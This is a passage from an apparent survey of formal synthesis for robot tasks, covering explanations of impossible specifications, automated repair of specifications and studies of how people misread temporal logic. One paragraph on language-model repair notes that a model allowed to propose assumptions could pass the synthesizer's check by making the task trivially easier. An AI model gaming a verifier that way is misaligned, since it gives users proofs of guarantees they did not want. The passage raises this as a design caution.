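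In each round, the screen shows the current goal and the state of the environment, and the user chooses where the robot goes and which of its devices are on. In the hospital game, the environment puts the person the robot must follow in the kitchen. When the user tries to send the robot in too, the map blacks out the kitchen and the screen shows that "Avoid the kitchen" forbids the move. The user can then see which instruction blocks the robot and how the environment's move brought that instruction into conflict with following the person.

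With two orders and one kitchen, a single round is enough to show the user that she can't win. In a bigger task, she may lose many times without being sure that every other move would have failed too, and might conclude that she played badly. Synthesis has already proved that no strategy wins, but she doesn't see that proof on the screen.

### What the user study tested

Lignos and colleagues put SLURP into a search-and-rescue video game. Each participant searched fourteen rooms with a simulated robot called Junior. Junior had to defuse bombs, while the participant rescued hostages and stopped hostage takers from escaping. The experimenters didn't tell participants which commands Junior would accept, and asked them only to speak to it naturally, as they would to a person who needed instructions.

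All 14 participants completed the four training scenarios and the final one, giving 628 commands in total. The researchers excluded 69 and analysed the remaining 559. Junior understood 526 of these (94.1%), and each led to a controller that the robot then executed.

Most of the 33 failures had mundane causes. In ten cases, the tagger mislabeled an order's verb because it was trained on newspaper text, which contains few orders. Nine failures involved verbs that SLURP couldn't connect to an action, such as "walk". Seven came from shorthand, nearly always the word "defuse".

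The participants usually recovered, with help from specific error messages. Someone who read "Sorry, but I don't know how to walk" could try "go" instead. A message saying only that the sentence couldn't be parsed would not have told them what to change. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the messages helped.

The 69 excluded inputs included typing errors, jokes, praise for the robot and repeats of commands that had already failed. They also included commands that Junior could not perform, such as going to a place that wasn't on the map. The paper doesn't give a number for each kind. Counting all 69 as failures would make the success rate 83.8%, but that would be too harsh because some of them, such as "good job", weren't commands.

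The study provides no evidence on whether people understand or trust explanations of why a task is impossible. It tested whether the software could understand English. The researchers had removed the commands that the robot couldn't carry out, and every command that the software understood was achievable. None of the analysed commands required a participant to read a core or play the game against the environment. Participants easily replaced "walk" with "go", but that is weak evidence of how they would respond to an impossible task, because swapping a verb is far simpler than deciding which of four orders to give up.

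The measure of understanding can also overstate how well SLURP understood commands, because software labelled each command from the system's own response. A command that SLURP misread but could execute would apparently have counted as a success.

### Pointing to a step that can't be taken

Researchers in automated planning have worked on the same problem but use a different kind of explanation. A planner typically searches for a finite sequence of actions that reaches a goal in an environment that only the agent changes. A planning task is unsolvable if no such sequence exists, which corresponds to an unsatisfiable specification rather than an unrealizable one.

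*Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people break a task into subgoals. If a taxi service tells four friends that one taxi can't take them all, a useful explanation would be that the taxi can't reach the subgoal of holding three passengers, because a new city rule allows only two.

An unsolvable task has no plans to take the subgoals from, so the method uses simplified models. A simplified model leaves out some of the facts, such as which paths are too rocky. Leaving facts out only removes obstacles, so every plan that works in the full model also works in the simplified one. The method also assumes that the user has a simplified model in mind. She expected the task to be possible, so she must be missing at least one of the facts that make it impossible.

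Their main example is a planetary rover that reports that it can't collect its samples. An operator with a poorer map asks why it doesn't take the rock sample from point P4 and the soil sample from P7. The software answers in three steps:

1. It searches for the cheapest set of facts that would make the task impossible in every model the operator might have in mind. Here these are the facts about which paths the rover can travel.
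2. It goes back to a simpler model in which plans still exist, and extracts the subgoals that all those plans share. One of them is being at P4.
3. It restores the missing facts and tests the subgoals in order until it finds one that the rover can't achieve.

The operator learns that the rover can't reach P4 because some paths are impassable. If every plan in the simplified model passes through P4, so does every plan in the full model, which means the whole task is impossible.

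The method can save the user a lot of reading. Sreedharan and colleagues roughly measured the effort by counting the places in the planning model where the facts to be explained appear. In a satellite domain, the count averaged 6 for an explanation and 43.6 for the full model. In the worst of their eight domains, the counts were 843 and 881, so the explanation saved the user very little reading. Average computing times ranged from 8 seconds to 34 minutes, which is too long for a conversation.

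They also ran two studies on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants read a dialogue in which Bob presents a delivery plan and Alice asks for an impossible alternative. The participants then chose the explanation they would prefer Bob to give.

| Valid responses | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | The unreachable subgoal; the subgoal with one failed plan; three failed plans | 94.8% chose an option with the subgoal, and 51.3% chose the subgoal alone |
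| 60 | The unreachable subgoal; the subgoal with one failed plan; one failed plan | 75.4% chose an option with the subgoal, and 44.2% chose the subgoal with the failed plan |

The first result is strong evidence that people don't want to read through three failed plans. The second is much weaker. Two of the three choices included the subgoal, so people choosing at random would have picked one of them 67% of the time, and 75% of 60 responses is not clearly above that. (The reported percentages fit 61 responses.) Both studies measured which explanation people liked, not whether they understood why the delivery was impossible or could have changed the request to make it possible.

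### Batteries, slopes and waypoints

A task can be logically consistent but fail for a physical reason, such as a flat battery. Lignos and colleagues say their explanations don't cover failures caused by the robot's dynamics. In *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, Sarwar and Ray (2025) apply the idea of subgoals to such cases. Their hybrid models combine discrete moves between places with quantities that change continuously.

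Their software first ignores the continuous part. It lists every route from start to goal up to a maximum length and finds the longest sequence of places, called waypoints, that all the routes visit in the same order. It then adds the physics back, checks the waypoints in order and reports the first one that the robot can't reach.

In one example, a rover on a five-by-five grid starts in cell 11 with 10 units of charge. It must collect soil in cell 1 and rock in cell 14, then reach its base in cell 25. Every route within the length limit visits cells 6, 1, 2, 3, 8, 13 and 14. The rover uses one unit of charge on a flat cell, two on a sampling cell and three on a slope. Cells 3 and 8 are slopes. If each cell takes one unit of time to cross, the rover enters cell 8 with two units of charge and needs three to leave it, so the software reports cell 13 as the first unreachable waypoint.

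This tells an engineer where the trouble starts, but she still has to look at the two slopes before cell 13 and work out that the battery is too small. Sarwar's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025), also describes a method that looks for the cause itself. It uses irreducible infeasible sets, which are minimal cores for constraints on quantities such as charge and time.

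The waypoints change with the limit on route length. In a warehouse example, the software found six waypoints with a limit of 12 moves and four with a limit of 17, because the longer routes could bypass the last two. In two of the benchmark domains, the only points common to all the routes were the start and the goal. In that case, the explanation is only that the goal is unreachable, which the user already knew.

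Sarwar and Ray tested speed and memory use on models with at most 100 places. Each explanation took between 0.03 and 25 seconds. They did not test the explanations on people. Their intended reader is a control engineer, and a nurse would learn less from an explanation that refers to "cell 13".

### Explanations in conversation

Cores, games and waypoints all give the user an answer in a form the designer chose in advance. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets users ask questions in their own words. It covers six types of question, which came from interviews with future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. Two of the types apply when the user insists on goals that cannot all be achieved together.

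The software answers "Why is the task unsolvable?" with minimal unsolvable subsets, which are minimal cores made up of goals. It answers "How can I make the task solvable?" with minimal correction sets, each a smallest set of goals that can be given up to make the task solvable. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match clash. Those two goals form the only minimal unsolvable subset. The parent can resolve the clash by skipping either dinner or the match, so each of these goals is a minimal correction set by itself.

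An ordinary planning algorithm computes these sets, and language models handle only the conversation. One identifies the type of question and the goals the user is asking about, another suggests questions, and a third puts the answer into words. The researchers added the suggestions after a pilot study in which lay users struggled to think of questions.

The third model is allowed to select from the conflicts and summarise them, and it usually has to because there can be hundreds. The sets it receives are exact, but its summary might drop a goal that matters or merge two conflicts. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. They did check 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the first model had interpreted 91 correctly. In some of the other nine, it passed on a question as a follow-up when the answer needed a new computation. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model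 from April 2025, so newer models may well do better.

Their experiment is the only one here in which people used explanations of impossibility to complete a task. They recruited 131 lay participants online and gave them 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. There were 19 possible activities, each worth points, with 224 minimal conflicts among them. Participants could earn a bonus for a high score. The software had no access to the point values, so it could explain conflicts but couldn't choose activities for the participants. One group used the language models, while the other picked questions from a fixed list and got answers from templates that listed every relevant conflict or correction.

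| | Language models (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores is far too small to be significant, but participants with the language models rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. They also asked half as many questions, partly because one question, such as "Can I add any other goals?", could trigger many queries at once. A designer who looked only at the ratings would have overestimated how much the conversation helped people plan.

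In the language-model group, participants who asked more questions tended to score higher (correlation 0.33). The template group showed no such link. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversation helps those who engage with it. That is possible, but participants chose how many questions to ask, and those who asked more may have differed in other ways.

The experiment also can't show whether explanations are better than none, because both groups had them. The researchers left out a third group without explanations because Eifler and others had found in 2022 that explaining goal conflicts worked better than giving no explanation. They also excluded anyone who never used the explanations, though a real system would have such users.

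### What each explanation lets a user do

The table compares these forms of explanation by showing what the nurse might be told in each about the blocked meal delivery. The researchers applied only the first form to this task.

| Explanation | What the nurse would learn | What she could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| List of conflicting orders | The delivery to r1 conflicts with the ban on hall_c. | Decide which of the two matters more. |
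| Game | She steers the robot and finds that it may not enter hall_c. | Try her own ideas and see which order forbids each one. |
| Unreachable subgoal | The robot has to pass through hall_c and can't. | Check whether the route is really closed. |
| Goals to give up | She can drop the ban or the delivery. | Pick one without studying the cause. |

A list of conflicting requirements is the quickest explanation to read, and if the list is minimal, every item contributes to the conflict. It works well when the user can see why the items conflict, and less well when the connection is unclear, such as when "Avoid the lounge" is listed for a task involving a camera. Naming an unreachable subgoal would help there. If the user were told that the robot needs to get into the lounge and can't, she would understand at once how the lounge relates to the camera.

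A subgoal is also the best choice when no order caused the problem. If a slope stops the rover, dropping an order won't help, but an engineer who knows where the rover gets stuck can fit a bigger battery. The drawback is that if one of her orders did block the route, she may not see which one.

The game takes the most time of the four, but only it shows what someone else would have to do for the task to fail, such as walking into the kitchen. The subgoal methods and the goal conflicts of Fouilhé and colleagues come from planning models without an opponent, so they cannot represent that condition. A nurse who has seen the move that makes the task fail can judge whether she would ever make it.

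## Can the system say what would make the task possible?

An explanation shows the nurse why her robot can't both follow her and avoid the kitchen, but she still has to decide what to change. Software can propose changes and run synthesis again after each one to see whether a controller now exists. It can assume more about the environment, demand less of the robot, give the robot a new skill, or ask the user to correct its map. Synthesis reliably shows whether the changed task is possible, but not whether the user would accept the change. Any impossible task will also pass this test if the software assumes something that can never be true, but that repair is worthless.

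### Mining assumptions from a counterstrategy

*Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) uses the environment's winning strategy to find missing assumptions. In one example, a lift serves three floors. It starts on the first floor with all the buttons off, and may move up only if somebody has pressed a button. The designer then adds a requirement that the lift visit every floor again and again, which makes the specification unrealizable because the environment can leave the buttons unpressed forever.

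The software looks for a repair as follows:

1. Compute a counterstrategy. In this case, nobody ever presses a button.
2. Find statements that are true of every run of the counterstrategy. They take three forms: something is eventually true forever, something is true at least once, or one thing is true and another follows at the next step.
3. Negate each statement. The negation is a candidate assumption, because an environment that obeys it can't follow the counterstrategy.
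4. Discard any candidate that contradicts the existing assumptions.
5. Add one of the remaining candidates and run the realizability check. If the task is still impossible, keep the candidate, compute a new counterstrategy and go back to step 2.

For the lift, this produces three candidates:

| True of the counterstrategy | Candidate assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From some point on, nobody presses a button. | Somebody presses a button again and again. | The task becomes possible. |
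| At some step, nobody presses a button. | Somebody presses a button at every step. | It contradicts the starting condition. |
| At some step and the one after it, nobody presses a button. | After any step without a press, somebody presses a button. | The task becomes possible. |

Alur and colleagues prefer the first candidate, which restricts people less than the third. But in an empty building nobody presses a button, so the guarantee no longer holds. Letting the lift move up without a button press would make the task possible without any assumption about people. The method can't produce that change, because it only adds assumptions.

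In an earlier method, by Li, Dworkin and Seshia (2011), the user writes templates, which are formulas with gaps, and the software tries every way of filling the gaps. A template for the lift needs three gaps, and each can hold a button or its negation, which gives eight candidates. Only one fits the counterstrategy. Ten signals would give 1,024 candidates. Alur and colleagues avoid this growth by deriving the candidates from the counterstrategy, though the user still chooses which signals may appear in them.

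The number of combinations can still become large when a repair needs several assumptions together. In the second case study, the arbiter for a shared connection on a chip, each counterstrategy gave fewer than nine candidates. If each gave eight, a search two levels deep would test up to 72 combinations, and a search four levels deep would test up to 4,680. The search in the case study stopped at two levels. Any repair the search returns makes the task possible, but the search can miss repairs that exist.

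The chip study also tested whether the method could recover an assumption that engineers had considered correct. Alur and colleagues deleted the assumption that the receiving device repeatedly finishes processing its data. The software found it after analysing one counterstrategy and five candidates. This is encouraging, but the test deleted only one assumption from an otherwise complete specification.

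### Assumptions that remove the difficulty

The software also proposed a repair that assumes one device on the chip never requests the connection after the first step. The proof then succeeds, but it applies only to a chip on which that device has nothing to do.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann examine this problem in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, using a controller that receives requests and cancellations. The controller must grant each request at some later step, but never in the step right after a cancellation or another grant. The environment can make this impossible by cancelling at every step. The table gives some of the assumptions they consider.

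| Assumption | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever cancels. | The task becomes possible, but the controller can ignore the cancel signal. |
| The cancel signal is off again and again. | The task becomes possible, but this restricts the environment even when there are no requests. |
| After each request, the cancel signal is off at that step or later. | This is too weak. Somebody can make a request during a grant, with the signal off, and then cancel forever. |
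| After each request, the cancel signal is off at some later step. | The task becomes possible. |
| After each request, at some later step the cancel signal is off or the controller issues a grant. | The task becomes possible, and the environment need not stop cancelling once it has its grant. |

A hospital robot built on the first assumption could have a stop button that does nothing, yet synthesis would succeed with that assumption just as it would with the last one.

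Chatterjee and colleagues therefore look for an assumption that restricts the environment as little as possible. But a task may have no single weakest assumption. In a version of one of their examples, a robot must either wait at door A until the nurse comes or wait at door B until the doctor comes. Assuming that the nurse will eventually come is enough, and so is assuming that the doctor will. Assuming only that at least one of them will come isn't enough, because the robot has to pick a door without knowing who will come.

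Their algorithm works on the game itself instead of on formulas. It first forbids the environment from making any move after which the robot couldn't succeed even with the environment's help. It then adds fairness conditions, which require the environment to make certain moves infinitely often if it has the opportunity infinitely often. Finding the smallest set of such moves is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method and probably none exists. The algorithm therefore finds a set from which no move can be removed, which may not be the smallest.

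Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, there is exactly one smallest set of forbidden moves. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) disputes one of their uniqueness claims. It compares assumptions by the behaviour they permit rather than the number of moves they forbid, and finds that infinitely many can be optimal. A designer therefore can't rely on mathematics to pick the right one.

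The result can also be hard to read. According to Alur and colleagues, this algorithm outputs an automaton that may not correspond to any LTL formula, so they look only for short formulas that a user can check. However, short formulas can be more restrictive. In one of their examples, the user can choose between "the clear signal is always off" and the longer "the clear signal is off whenever there is no request", which forbids less.

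A search that adds one assumption after another can also keep some that are no longer needed. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) describes the search as a tree, in which each branch accumulates assumptions until the task becomes possible or the assumptions contradict each other. One repair for the chip contained the deleted assumption, which was enough by itself, and an extra restriction that only narrowed the guarantee. Software can find such unneeded assumptions by removing each new assumption in turn and rechecking realizability.

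### Asking less of the robot

Assumptions do not help if the task is unsatisfiable, for example if the robot has to patrol offices A, B and C but a wall cuts it off from C.

Raman and Kress-Gazit summarise two ways to revise such a task. Fainekos defined an ordering on LTL formulas that determines which are valid relaxations of the original. When the robot can't reach a place, his method deletes the demands to be there, which here leaves a patrol of A and B. When the orders contradict each other, the method permits the forbidden moves needed to reach the goal. Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan looked for the smallest revision, the one that removes the fewest constraints from an automaton for the task. They gave an exact algorithm, which uses a SAT solver, and approximate ones. Raman and Kress-Gazit point out that neither approach handles reactive specifications, so neither could repair "Follow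 me" and "Avoid the kitchen".

Counting constraints treats them all as equally important. Suppose a robot has to take medicine to a ward at night, and it can either go through a room where a patient is sleeping, which breaks one rule, or cross two wet floors, which breaks two. The smallest revision sends the robot past the sleeping patient because that breaks only one rule, although most nurses would choose the wet floors.

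Least-violating planning deals with this by retaining all the rules and assigning a penalty for breaking each one. If waking a patient has a penalty of 5 and crossing a wet floor has a penalty of 1, the robot crosses two wet floors rather than going through the bedroom. With six wet floors, the penalty would be 6 and the robot would go through the bedroom. A strict priority order prevents this, because no number of minor violations can then outweigh a major one. But it can produce absurd results, such as a robot that crosses a hundred wet floors to avoid a bedroom that is probably empty.

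For a patrol that never ends, the total cost may be infinite for every plan, so the planner has to compare plans by another measure, such as the cost of each round. When people can interfere, it has to compare the worst cost that each controller could incur. For the nurse's robot, a priority order would settle the kitchen conflict in advance. The robot would wait at the door if the ban came first and go in if following the nurse came first.

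Weakening a task by hand carries risks too. Maoz and Ringert originally required their Lego forklift to keep delivering cargo forever, but they weakened this requirement because obstacles could block the forklift infinitely often. The forklift now has to do one of three things again and again: drop its cargo, have its emergency switch on, or detect a low obstacle away from a station. A forklift that parks in front of a box and stays there meets the literal requirement, even if it could have driven around the box. The change was meant to allow only for a forklift that is blocked.

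### Giving the robot a new skill

Adding an assumption or weakening the task leaves the user with a smaller guarantee, but adding a skill can leave both the task and the assumptions unchanged.

In this line of work, a skill is an action with preconditions, which define when the robot can use it, postconditions, which define what may be true afterwards, and sometimes intermediate states. *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations* (2022) extends a repair method that Pacheck and colleagues published in 2020. When a specification is unrealizable, the method can propose a new skill or change an existing one. It can add preconditions, so that the robot can use the skill in more situations, or remove postconditions, so that the skill has fewer possible outcomes. Suppose a robot's push leaves a box on either the left or the right of a table,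 and the task requires it on the left. Removing "right" from the postconditions makes the task possible in logic, but somebody still has to build a robot that always pushes the box to the left.

*Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (2022) adds a check for this. After the software proposes a skill, it tries to implement that skill on the robot. If this works, it adds the skill to the specification; otherwise, it adds a constraint that rules the proposal out. It then runs synthesis again, and repeats the repair if the task is still impossible. This all happens before the robot starts, so the final controller has the usual guarantee. The method never removes any of the robot's original skills, but the user can forbid the robot from using one.

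*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) applies the same idea after something unexpected happens. In one example, a factory robot carries a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. The designer assumes that the cup can become empty only on a table, and bans empty cups from one area. The cup then becomes empty while the robot is carrying it towards that area, and the robot's existing skill would take the empty cup into the banned area. The repair adds a skill for turning back, so the robot can return the cup to the loading table and wait for somebody to fill it.

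The software searches for such a skill by alternately changing preconditions and postconditions, partly at random. It then tries removing each new skill, keeps only those the task needs, and uses a motion planner to work out the movements. The random choices make the search inefficient, especially in large workspaces, where there are many states.

### Language models that propose skills

Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *INPROVF*, replace this search with a language model, but still check its proposals with a synthesizer. The software works in four stages:

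1. A language model translates the robot's propositions and its current controller into ordinary English.
2. The model receives this description, the task and the broken assumption, and proposes new skills in a fixed format.
3. The software relaxes the assumption to allow what just happened, adds the new skills, and checks whether the specification is realizable.
4. If it isn't, the software computes a counterstrategy and tells the model what went wrong, such as which skill breaks a safety rule or which goal the robot still can't reach. The model then tries again, up to five times.

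In one failed attempt, the model proposed a skill that would have put the robot in the same place as a traffic cone. The feedback named the skill and the rule it broke.

Meng and colleagues tested 12 broken assumptions, three in each of four simulated workspaces, and ran each test three times.

| Version | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| Full system | 97.2% (35 of 36) |
| Without the counterstrategy feedback | 72.2% (26 of 36) |
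| Without the translation into English | 55.6% (20 of 36) |

Their earlier method, which uses no language model, took an average of 144 seconds in the smallest workspace, and the new one took 92. The 92 seconds exclude translating that workspace and its controller into English, which took the language model about 82 seconds. Robots can reuse the translation, but the old method would be faster for a first repair there. In the three larger workspaces, the old method never finished within the 50-minute limit. In one of them, the researchers let it run for more than five hours, until the computer ran out of memory.

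The language model was o1-preview, from September 2024, and current models would probably need fewer attempts. Even with a better model, the synthesizer would confirm only that the robot could complete the task if it had the new skills. A motion planner would still have to check whether the robot's arm and wheels can perform them.

This division of labour works well because the model may propose only skills. The requirements stay fixed and the assumptions become weaker, so the model can't pass the check by making the task easier. If it could also propose assumptions, one such as "nobody ever cancels" would pass. Designers who use a language model for repair therefore need to decide which parts of the specification it may change.

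Other recent work repairs the formulas themselves. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies repair to safety shields, using the classic example of a pump that must keep a mine from flooding without igniting methane. If the rules require the pump to run when the water is high and to stop when there is methane, they conflict when both happen at once. Assuming that this never happens would restore the proof, but the miners would be unprotected if it did. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) represents a specification as individual assumptions and guarantees so that software can reason about each one separately, but somebody would still have to decide whether a flood or an explosion in the mine is worse.

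### Asking the user about the map

Sometimes a task is possible, but the robot lacks the information it needs. In *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots*, Rosser, Arkin and colleagues (2023) let the robot ask for it. They simulated Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. The robot's information included three of the station's modules, Kibo, Harmony and Columbus, but not how they were connected.

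In one test, the robot was in Kibo. The user told it that Kibo was connected to Harmony, then ordered it to go to Columbus. Synthesis failed because the robot's map contained no route to Columbus. The software then added one possible connection at a time to a copy of the map and ran synthesis again each time. When a connection made the task possible, the robot asked the user whether it existed. The user said no to a connection between Kibo and Columbus, then yes to one between Harmony and Columbus. The robot added that connection to its map and set off. The computing took about 10 seconds in total, not counting the user's typing.

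Because of synthesis, the robot asks only about connections that would help. The user needs to know the station, but she doesn't need to know logic. However, the robot accepts her answer as fact, so if she says yes by mistake, the proof will cover a route that doesn't exist.

The software also considers only one missing connection at a time. If the user had told the robot nothing about the map, a direct link from Kibo to Columbus would have been the only single connection that helped. After she ruled it out, the robot would have had no more questions, although two true connections together would have solved the problem. Six modules have 15 possible connections and 105 pairs of connections, so a robot that considers pairs could have many more questions to ask. Rosser and colleagues plan to extend the method to several missing facts. So far they have demonstrated the current method in three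 scripted scenarios and haven't tested it with users who might misunderstand a question.

### Choosing a repair

Software can rank repairs by how little they restrict the environment, how few rules they drop, how small a penalty they incur for broken rules, or how easy they are to read. These criteria often produce different rankings, and none of them shows whether an assumption is true or a rule matters. Someone has to approve the repair, and who that should be depends on what the repair changes.

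| Change | What synthesis establishes | What remains to be judged | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New assumption | The robot will succeed if the assumption is true. | Will it stay true? | Somebody who knows the place, or whose behaviour it describes |
| Weaker task | The robot can do what remains. | Can the user do without the rest? | The user, or whoever made the rule |
| New skill | The robot will succeed if it has the skill. | Can the hardware perform it safely? | An engineer, with a motion planner |
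| New connection on the map | The robot will succeed if the connection exists. | Does it exist? | Somebody who has seen the building |

It makes sense to check the map first, then to add a new skill if the robot can perform it, because neither change requires the user to give anything up. Dropping an order or adding an assumption always does, so the software should show the user what could happen as a result. She would learn far more from "The robot will ignore the cancel button" than from a formula in which the cancel signal is always off.

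In the kitchen conflict, the assumption "the nurse never enters the kitchen" is useful because the nurse can make it true by staying out. If the robot had to follow any member of staff, the same assumption would be a prediction about dozens of people, and she couldn't vouch for it. The alternative is to lift the ban on the robot entering the kitchen, but she may not have the authority to do that. If the hospital keeps robots out for hygiene, she needs permission from whoever made that rule, even though the software presents it as one of her own orders.

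## Does the formula say what the user meant?

Whoever approves the original orders or a repair is approving a formula, or someone's paraphrase of one. The proof covers only the formula, so if the formula requires something other than what the nurse meant, the robot will do the wrong thing even though the proof is correct.

The software of Lignos and colleagues treats "Go to the hallway" as a single visit, so the robot may drive in and straight out. A nurse who wanted it to wait for her there could find it gone. The software translates "Don't go to the hallway" into □¬hallway, a permanent ban. If she gave that order because the floor was wet, the robot will still stay out after the floor dries.

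The ban is also not the logical negation of the visit. The formulas for the visit include the rule that the robot must record having been in the hallway, and their negation is true if the robot breaks that rule. A robot that drives through the hallway without recording a visit therefore satisfies the negation, even though it violates the ban.

### How people misread temporal logic

A roboticist began a research talk with a short introduction to LTL that contained a mistake. No one pointed it out, though some of the audience knew the logic. The incident prompted *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL.

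The study had four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on a university logic course wrote questions for one another, and the team built its later tests from the questions that caused the most trouble. The later rounds involved 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
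|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas is the harder task, and it is also the one that matters most here, since synthesis starts from whatever somebody wrote. The sentences were short and concerned three coloured lights or a toy locomotive. These are the main misconceptions:

| Misconception | Example | What goes wrong |
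|---|---|---|
| Weak "until" | x U y | People think y need never happen, but it must. |
| Exclusive "until" | x U y | People think x has to stop when y starts, but both may be true. |
| Missing "always" | □(x ⇒ y) instead of □(x ⇒ □y) | After x, y should hold forever. The formula requires it only while x holds. |
| Missing "eventually" | x instead of ◇x | The formula requires x at the very first step. |
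| Wrong step | x ∧ y instead of x ∧ ○y | The writer meant "x and then y" but required both at once. |
| Eager "eventually" | ◇(x ∧ ○□¬x) for "x is true in exactly one state" | x may be true many times before the last time. |

A correct formula for the last sentence is ¬x U (x ∧ ○□¬x). Four of the researchers' answers contained the eager "eventually", and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a robotics paper. When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out an "always". When they translated formulas into English, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 researchers took "until" in its weak sense. Under that reading, a robot ordered not to deliver a package until it reaches office B or C could comply by delivering nothing.

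Specialists make mistakes too. Greenman and colleagues describe one common wrong answer, (□red) U ¬red, as unsatisfiable, but by the definition of "until" it is true of every run that starts with the red light off.

### Can people check a finished specification?

Even if software writes the formula, somebody still has to judge whether it is right. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this. They used signal temporal logic (STL), which applies temporal operators with time limits to measured quantities, as in "the speed stays below 2 for the next 10 seconds".

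The 62 participants looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red agents, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 specifications for blue's plans and chose one of three answers for each:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

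Participants first learned the rules and notation and did practice questions with feedback. They earned money for correct answers. On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

Picking among the three answers at random would score 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50% and beat the average participant. The scoring was rather strict, since a participant who rightly rejected a specification but gave the wrong reason got no credit. Even so, the pattern of mistakes is worrying, because participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped after finding one winning plan instead of checking whether every permitted plan would win.

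A user who approves a bad specification gets a proof of the wrong property. This is more dangerous than rejecting a good specification, which only wastes some time.

The experiment presented the same specification as a raw formula, as a version with English words in place of symbols, each condition on its own line and nested parts indented, and as a decision tree. Participants liked the English version best, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. The length and nesting of the formulas made no significant difference either, though all the formulas were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

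Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 who knew the field well. Those 13 were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. If a hospital asks an expert to check a specification, the expert's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the specification is right.

The task was new to every participant, so people who check specifications professionally might do better. It also differs from checking one's own instructions. Still, this evidence is closer to what a user needs than most in the field. Siu and colleagues searched for papers that called temporal logic interpretable, explainable or transparent, and found 25 that claimed people could understand such specifications. None of those papers had tested the claim on anyone other than the researchers themselves.

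A model checker could have answered every question in the experiment if somebody had first written "blue wins" as a formula, but a person would then have had to check that formula.

### Better notation, examples and training

Some mistakes come from the notation, which designers can fix. The specification language Electrum used "after" for ○. In English, "after" connects two clauses, so students put a condition on each side of it. Electrum treated the gap between two terms as "and", so it accepted these formulas with a meaning nobody had intended. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" for their last round, which seemed to help. The board that maintains Alloy, the modelling language that Electrum extends, agreed to treat a gap as "and" only at a line break, so these formulas now cause an error.

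Misconceptions about "until" or "eventually" will probably survive a change of notation. Siu and colleagues suggest showing users example runs beside each specification, or letting them choose the valid one from several, which would make it harder to approve a specification without checking it. They also suggest training people to look for broken rules, as auditors are trained to do, because logic courses mostly teach how to construct rules. They cite Vinter's work on the specification language Z, where years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did. All of these suggestions still needed testing when Siu and colleagues made them.

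*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes one such tool, STL Debugger. The user writes an STL formula, the tool produces example signals, and the user revises the formula if an example doesn't match what she meant. The researchers used it while formalising dangerous traffic situations from a standard for automated driving, and found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic. Their experience is encouraging, but they didn't compare it with that of people who worked without the tool.

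### Translation by language models

The rule-based translator of Lignos and colleagues handles only commands covered by its hand-written templates. A language model accepts any sentence and nearly always returns something that looks like a formula, whether or not it has interpreted the command correctly.

*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) uses small models that an organisation can run on its own computers, so it needn't send confidential requirements to an outside company. The software finds similar sentences with known translations and adds them to the prompt. It restricts the model's output to the grammar of LTL, sends any parsing errors back to the model, and then checks whether the formulas contradict one another.

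On 70 common requirements, these aids raised the accuracy of the best of the four models, Qwen2.5-14B, from 68.5% to 78.6%, and that of the weakest, Mistral-7B, from 7% to 40%. Adding only the grammar of LTL to the prompt, however, halved Qwen's accuracy to 34%. In Qwen's best configuration, 97% of its formulas were grammatical but only 78.6% were correct, so about one in five was well-formed but had the wrong meaning.

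They also used a set of 36 hard sentences from nl2spec, an earlier tool that shows the user which part of a sentence produced each part of the formula and lets her correct any part.

| Software | Model | Correct on the 36 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| nl2spec, first attempt | Codex | 44.4% |
| nl2spec, after a user's corrections | Codex | 86.1% |
| LTLGuard, with similar examples available | Qwen2.5-14B | 75.0% |
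| LTLGuard, without them | Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0% |

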